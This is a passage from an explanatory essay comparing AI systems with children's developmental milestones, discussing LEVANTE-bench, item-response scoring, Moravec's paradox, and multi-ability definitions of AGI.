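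Ohlsson and colleagues did not think they had found a program with a four-year-old's verbal abilities, and cited the large differences between the parts as one reason. That reason is not very strong on its own, because some children have equally uneven profiles. ConceptNet's mistakes are better evidence. One riddle described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might well answer "tiger" but would be unlikely to answer "farm".

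The score was also unstable in a way that children's scores are not. When the researchers switched to a newer release of ConceptNet with about 5 per cent more concepts, its score for similarities fell from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations. The newer release still usually had a good answer among its top five, but did not always put it first.

Any current chat model would find these questions easy, but it is still unclear how to choose an age for the machine and which parts of the test to count.

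### Giving models and children the same questions

Researchers can avoid converting scores into ages by giving children and models the same questions and comparing the answers directly. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 22 vision-language models and 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. LEVANTE is an international project that collects data on children's development. The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, mental rotation (telling a rotated copy of a shape from its mirror image) and matrix reasoning (choosing the picture that completes a pattern).

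The children did not all get the same questions, because the computer chose harder ones for children who were doing well. Their percentages of right answers therefore can't be compared. The project instead uses item-response scoring. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a child of ability θ has this chance of answering a question of difficulty δ correctly:

P(right) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

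If a child's ability is 1.5 and a question's difficulty is 0.5, the chance of a correct answer is e¹ / (1 + e¹), or about 73 per cent. For a question of difficulty 2.5, it falls to 27 per cent. The project also allows for guessing. With four options, a child who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, so the 73 per cent becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80 per cent.

In the Rasch model, questions have the same order of difficulty for every child. Tan and colleagues found that this order does not hold for AI models, so researchers cannot convert a model's θ into an age by looking up when children typically reach it. Questions that were easier for children tended to be only slightly easier for the models. In mathematics, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had the most trouble counting things in a picture. Rotating flat shapes was easier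 than rotating solid ones for children, but harder for the models.

The differences between tasks were larger still. Models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but poorly on matrix reasoning, and all of them were close to chance on mental rotation. GPT-5.3 answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly, yet it could not reliably tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. No single age describes such a system, and a score at chance does not correspond even to a low age, because anyone who did not understand the task would get the same score. Tan and colleagues do, however, point to specialised neural networks that perform mental rotation very well.

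The wording of the instructions can also change a small model's apparent age. One of the smallest models, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored from 48 to 84 per cent on vocabulary, depending on the wording.

### Comparing the mistakes

Two test-takers with the same score may make quite different mistakes, as the children's picture-choice tests in DevBench also showed. To measure this, Tan and colleagues asked each model every question at least ten times, in a different order each time, and compared its spread of answers with that of children of similar ability. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

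D = Σ d × ln(d / m)

Here *d* is the share of children who chose an option, and *m* is the share of the model's answers that went to it. The sum covers all the options. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as the model underuses options that children choose.

Suppose children have to match "The dog is chased by the boy" to one of four pictures. Many young children get such sentences the wrong way round. The numbers here are invented:

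| | Boy chases dog (right) | Dog chases boy | Both sit | Dog alone | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Model B | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Random guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.37 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.8 |

Models A and B are right equally often, but only A confuses who is chasing whom, as the children do.

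On mathematics, sentences and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able, often younger, children, and larger models' answers were more like those of abler children. The table suggests that this is because models resemble children of similar accuracy, rather than because small models misunderstand sentences in the way young children do, though that is possible. A small model that often guesses, for example, will resemble children who often guess. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

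The last row of the table also shows a weakness of the measure. D is infinite if a model never picks an option that some children pick, so Tan and colleagues added a trillionth to every share, which makes D finite but still enormous. With only ten answers, a model that picks an option 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of never picking it. When that happens, even a model that imitates the children perfectly could get a D above 1, worse than Model B's. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but does not remove the bias against models that give the same answer every time.

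Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, made similar comparisons on a much larger scale, though not specifically with children. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and ran them on 50 models. Many of the questions, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for an accident, have no right answer. Because models tend to repeat themselves, the researchers asked them to state how people's answers would be distributed, and used distance measures that cannot exceed 1.

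They also squared the correlation between the models' average answers and people's, which gives 1 for a perfect match. The best models scored 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on pictures and 0.43 on video. By the same measure, one half of the human participants scored 0.92 or higher against the other half. Models improved over two years, but far more slowly than on tests of mathematics and programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning.

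Wu and colleagues doubt that better reasoning explains models' unusual answers, because Gemini was right 73 per cent of the time and people 79 per cent in the experiments that reported accuracy. Only 11 experiments did, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that at least some of the mismatch comes from models' mistakes.

### Do machines have to grow up in the same order?

HAL's developers planned to take their program through a child's milestones one after another. Adams and colleagues drew up a broader plan of this kind, beginning at a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They wanted to map the way to human-level AI but could not agree on a starting point, so they settled on following human development from birth to adulthood.

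Their map has two axes. One follows Piaget's four stages: sensing and moving in the first two years, early mental images and language, logical thinking about classes and numbers, and adolescents' reasoning about hypothetical situations. The other follows the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children gain from other people. In his account, children first think out loud and later silently, manage slightly harder tasks with an adult's help than alone, and adopt their culture's tools, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is at the far corner, where both kinds of development are complete.

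The map is more flexible than HAL's plan because it orders milestones by how much human development they require but sets no fixed route between them. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which accompanied a roadmap by the company GoodAI, likewise describes its skills as only partly ordered. It takes the order from Piaget but allows that other orders might be useful.

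Children reach milestones in a typical order for several reasons, most of which don't apply to machines. Neither a child nor a machine can add fractions without understanding whole numbers. But children learn long division at nine or ten mainly because schools teach it then, and they reach for things before they talk partly because of how their bodies mature. Those two reasons don't apply to a model that has no body and learns from the whole internet at once instead of following a school timetable.

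The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed in 1988 that the order of difficulty for machines would be almost the opposite. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among the fallacies of AI research, and quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that "easy things are hard".

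Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* replies that nobody has tested the claim. A test would have to compare how difficult a fair sample of all tasks is for people and for machines. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they would seem to support the paradox even if it were false. The essay adds that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

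This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends a narrower version, which applies only to skills that evolution refined for a long time and that mattered a great deal for survival. Basic communication is old but was under little pressure to improve, so it doesn't count. Erdil suggests identifying these skills by how much people differ in them. Nearly everyone is about equally good at walking across a room, which suggests that evolution has already optimised it, whereas the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones. Erdil therefore predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and much of software engineering, well before the work of plumbers and surgeons.

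The mathematical part of that prediction has held up well. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* said that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields like scientific research was "still very much unsolved". In October 2026, OpenAI published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which included a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1991. At the start of 2026, the best model tested on BabyVision was still about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds on the questions given to both.

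Those two results contrast less than they seem to, because by July models that could run code had almost caught up with adults on BabyVision. GPT-5.3 is a clearer example, since the same model got all the mathematics right but did no better than chance at mental rotation. This shows that a machine can reach a later human milestone without reaching an earlier one, or at least without demonstrating it on the usual test.

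Questions that children find easy are on average slightly easier for models too, and models mastered simple sentences long before research mathematics. The human order of milestones is therefore a weak guide to what a machine will do next, and so is the reverse order.

### What makes a milestone informative

Most babies crawl before they walk, but some learn to walk normally without ever crawling. Crawling is a milestone because it is typical, but walking doesn't depend on it. A milestone is a better measure of a machine's progress if later abilities depend on it, as adding fractions depends on whole numbers.

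It should also predict those abilities in practice. A test has construct validity if it measures the broader ability it is meant to measure, and *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks lack it, because good scores on them rarely predict what a model can do in the real world. A correlation between two tests is not enough evidence, because larger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any test will predict almost any other. Researchers would need to compare models of similar size, or train a model on the earlier ability and check whether the later one improves.

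Finally, shortcuts should be hard to find. The lecture essay describes puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on similar puzzles. When researchers changed the order of some letters in the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. The models' earlier scores had therefore depended partly on knowing the usual alphabet.

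Toddler-level conversation is a poor milestone by all these standards. The chat models of the 2020s never went through a stage of talking like toddlers, so adult conversation evidently doesn't depend on it. The judgment that HAL talked like a 15-month-old was not a sign that it would go on to talk like an adult. A toddler's conversation is also the easiest kind to fake.

Adult conversation is a more informative test for work that people do in words. An assistant has to follow what a customer means and remember what was said an hour ago. A long conversation with a probing judge tests both abilities better than five minutes of small talk, which a system can get through with shortcuts.

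Whether infant-level tests are informative depends on what the machine is for. A robot that forgets objects once they are out of sight will be useless in a kitchen, so tidying up requires object permanence. Proving theorems apparently doesn't require it, at least not the kind that surprise scores measure. Language models prove theorems without video models trained for physical prediction, and even those video models remain weak on IntPhys 2. It is less clear that a good surprise score predicts a good robot, because babies pass looking-time tests months before they can search for hidden objects, and faulty splices in IntPhys gave models a shortcut.

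Search tests in unfamiliar places seem better on all counts, because a robot that finds the right cup in a strange house has done part of the real job. An extreme version is the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. MIRI also describes harder tests, such as a robot that enrols at a university, attends classes and earns a degree. Tests like these leave much less room for shortcuts than a benchmark does. But if the robot fails to make the coffee, narrower tests are useful for finding out whether it lost track of the cup or could not grip the kettle.

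### Scoring many abilities instead of one age

A more promising alternative to a single age is a profile with a separate score for each ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of their mental abilities. They divide these into ten areas worth 10 points each:

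| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories because they did not carry what they learned in one conversation into the next. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the totals are mainly useful for showing how the scheme works.

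The abilities that have dominated tests of infant-level cognition and conversation get very little weight in it. Intuitive physics is covered under spotting something implausible in a video, one of several skills that share 4 points. "Natural conversation" shares 3 points with having a natural voice, and concerns only whether the machine replies without long delays or interruptions. What the machine says counts under other headings, such as reasoning and knowledge.

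*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets strength in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds criticises the equal weights and doubts that a system unable to remember anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however fast it is. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh because it would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 per cent and still be severely impaired by amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

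A profile only partly avoids the problem with age equivalents. The ten areas come from a theory that psychologists built by finding which test scores rise and fall together in people, and a machine's abilities may not group the same way. In LEVANTE-bench, adding and counting both belong to mathematics, but a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Ten scores require fewer assumptions than one age, but each still averages skills that may be largely unrelated in a machine.

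Google DeepMind has proposed two frameworks. *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates systems by how capable they are and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, planning and self-control, and social cognition. Evaluators would give secret tests of each faculty to the machine and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of adults the machine beats on each faculty, with no overall score. If the machine has built-in tools, the adults should get the same ones. This rule would have made BabyVision's scores with code easier to interpret.

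Burnell and colleagues pay particular attention to a machine that beats the median adult on all ten faculties. Probably only a minority of adults would meet this standard themselves. If the faculties were unrelated, about one adult in a thousand would (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), but they are related, so the share is higher. The framework has so far produced profiles only for hypothetical machines, because several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, lack good tests.

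The forecasting site Metaculus takes a different approach in its question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A single system has to pass every test on a short list, so a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. The tests include a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, tests of knowledge and programming, and assembling a model car from its parts.
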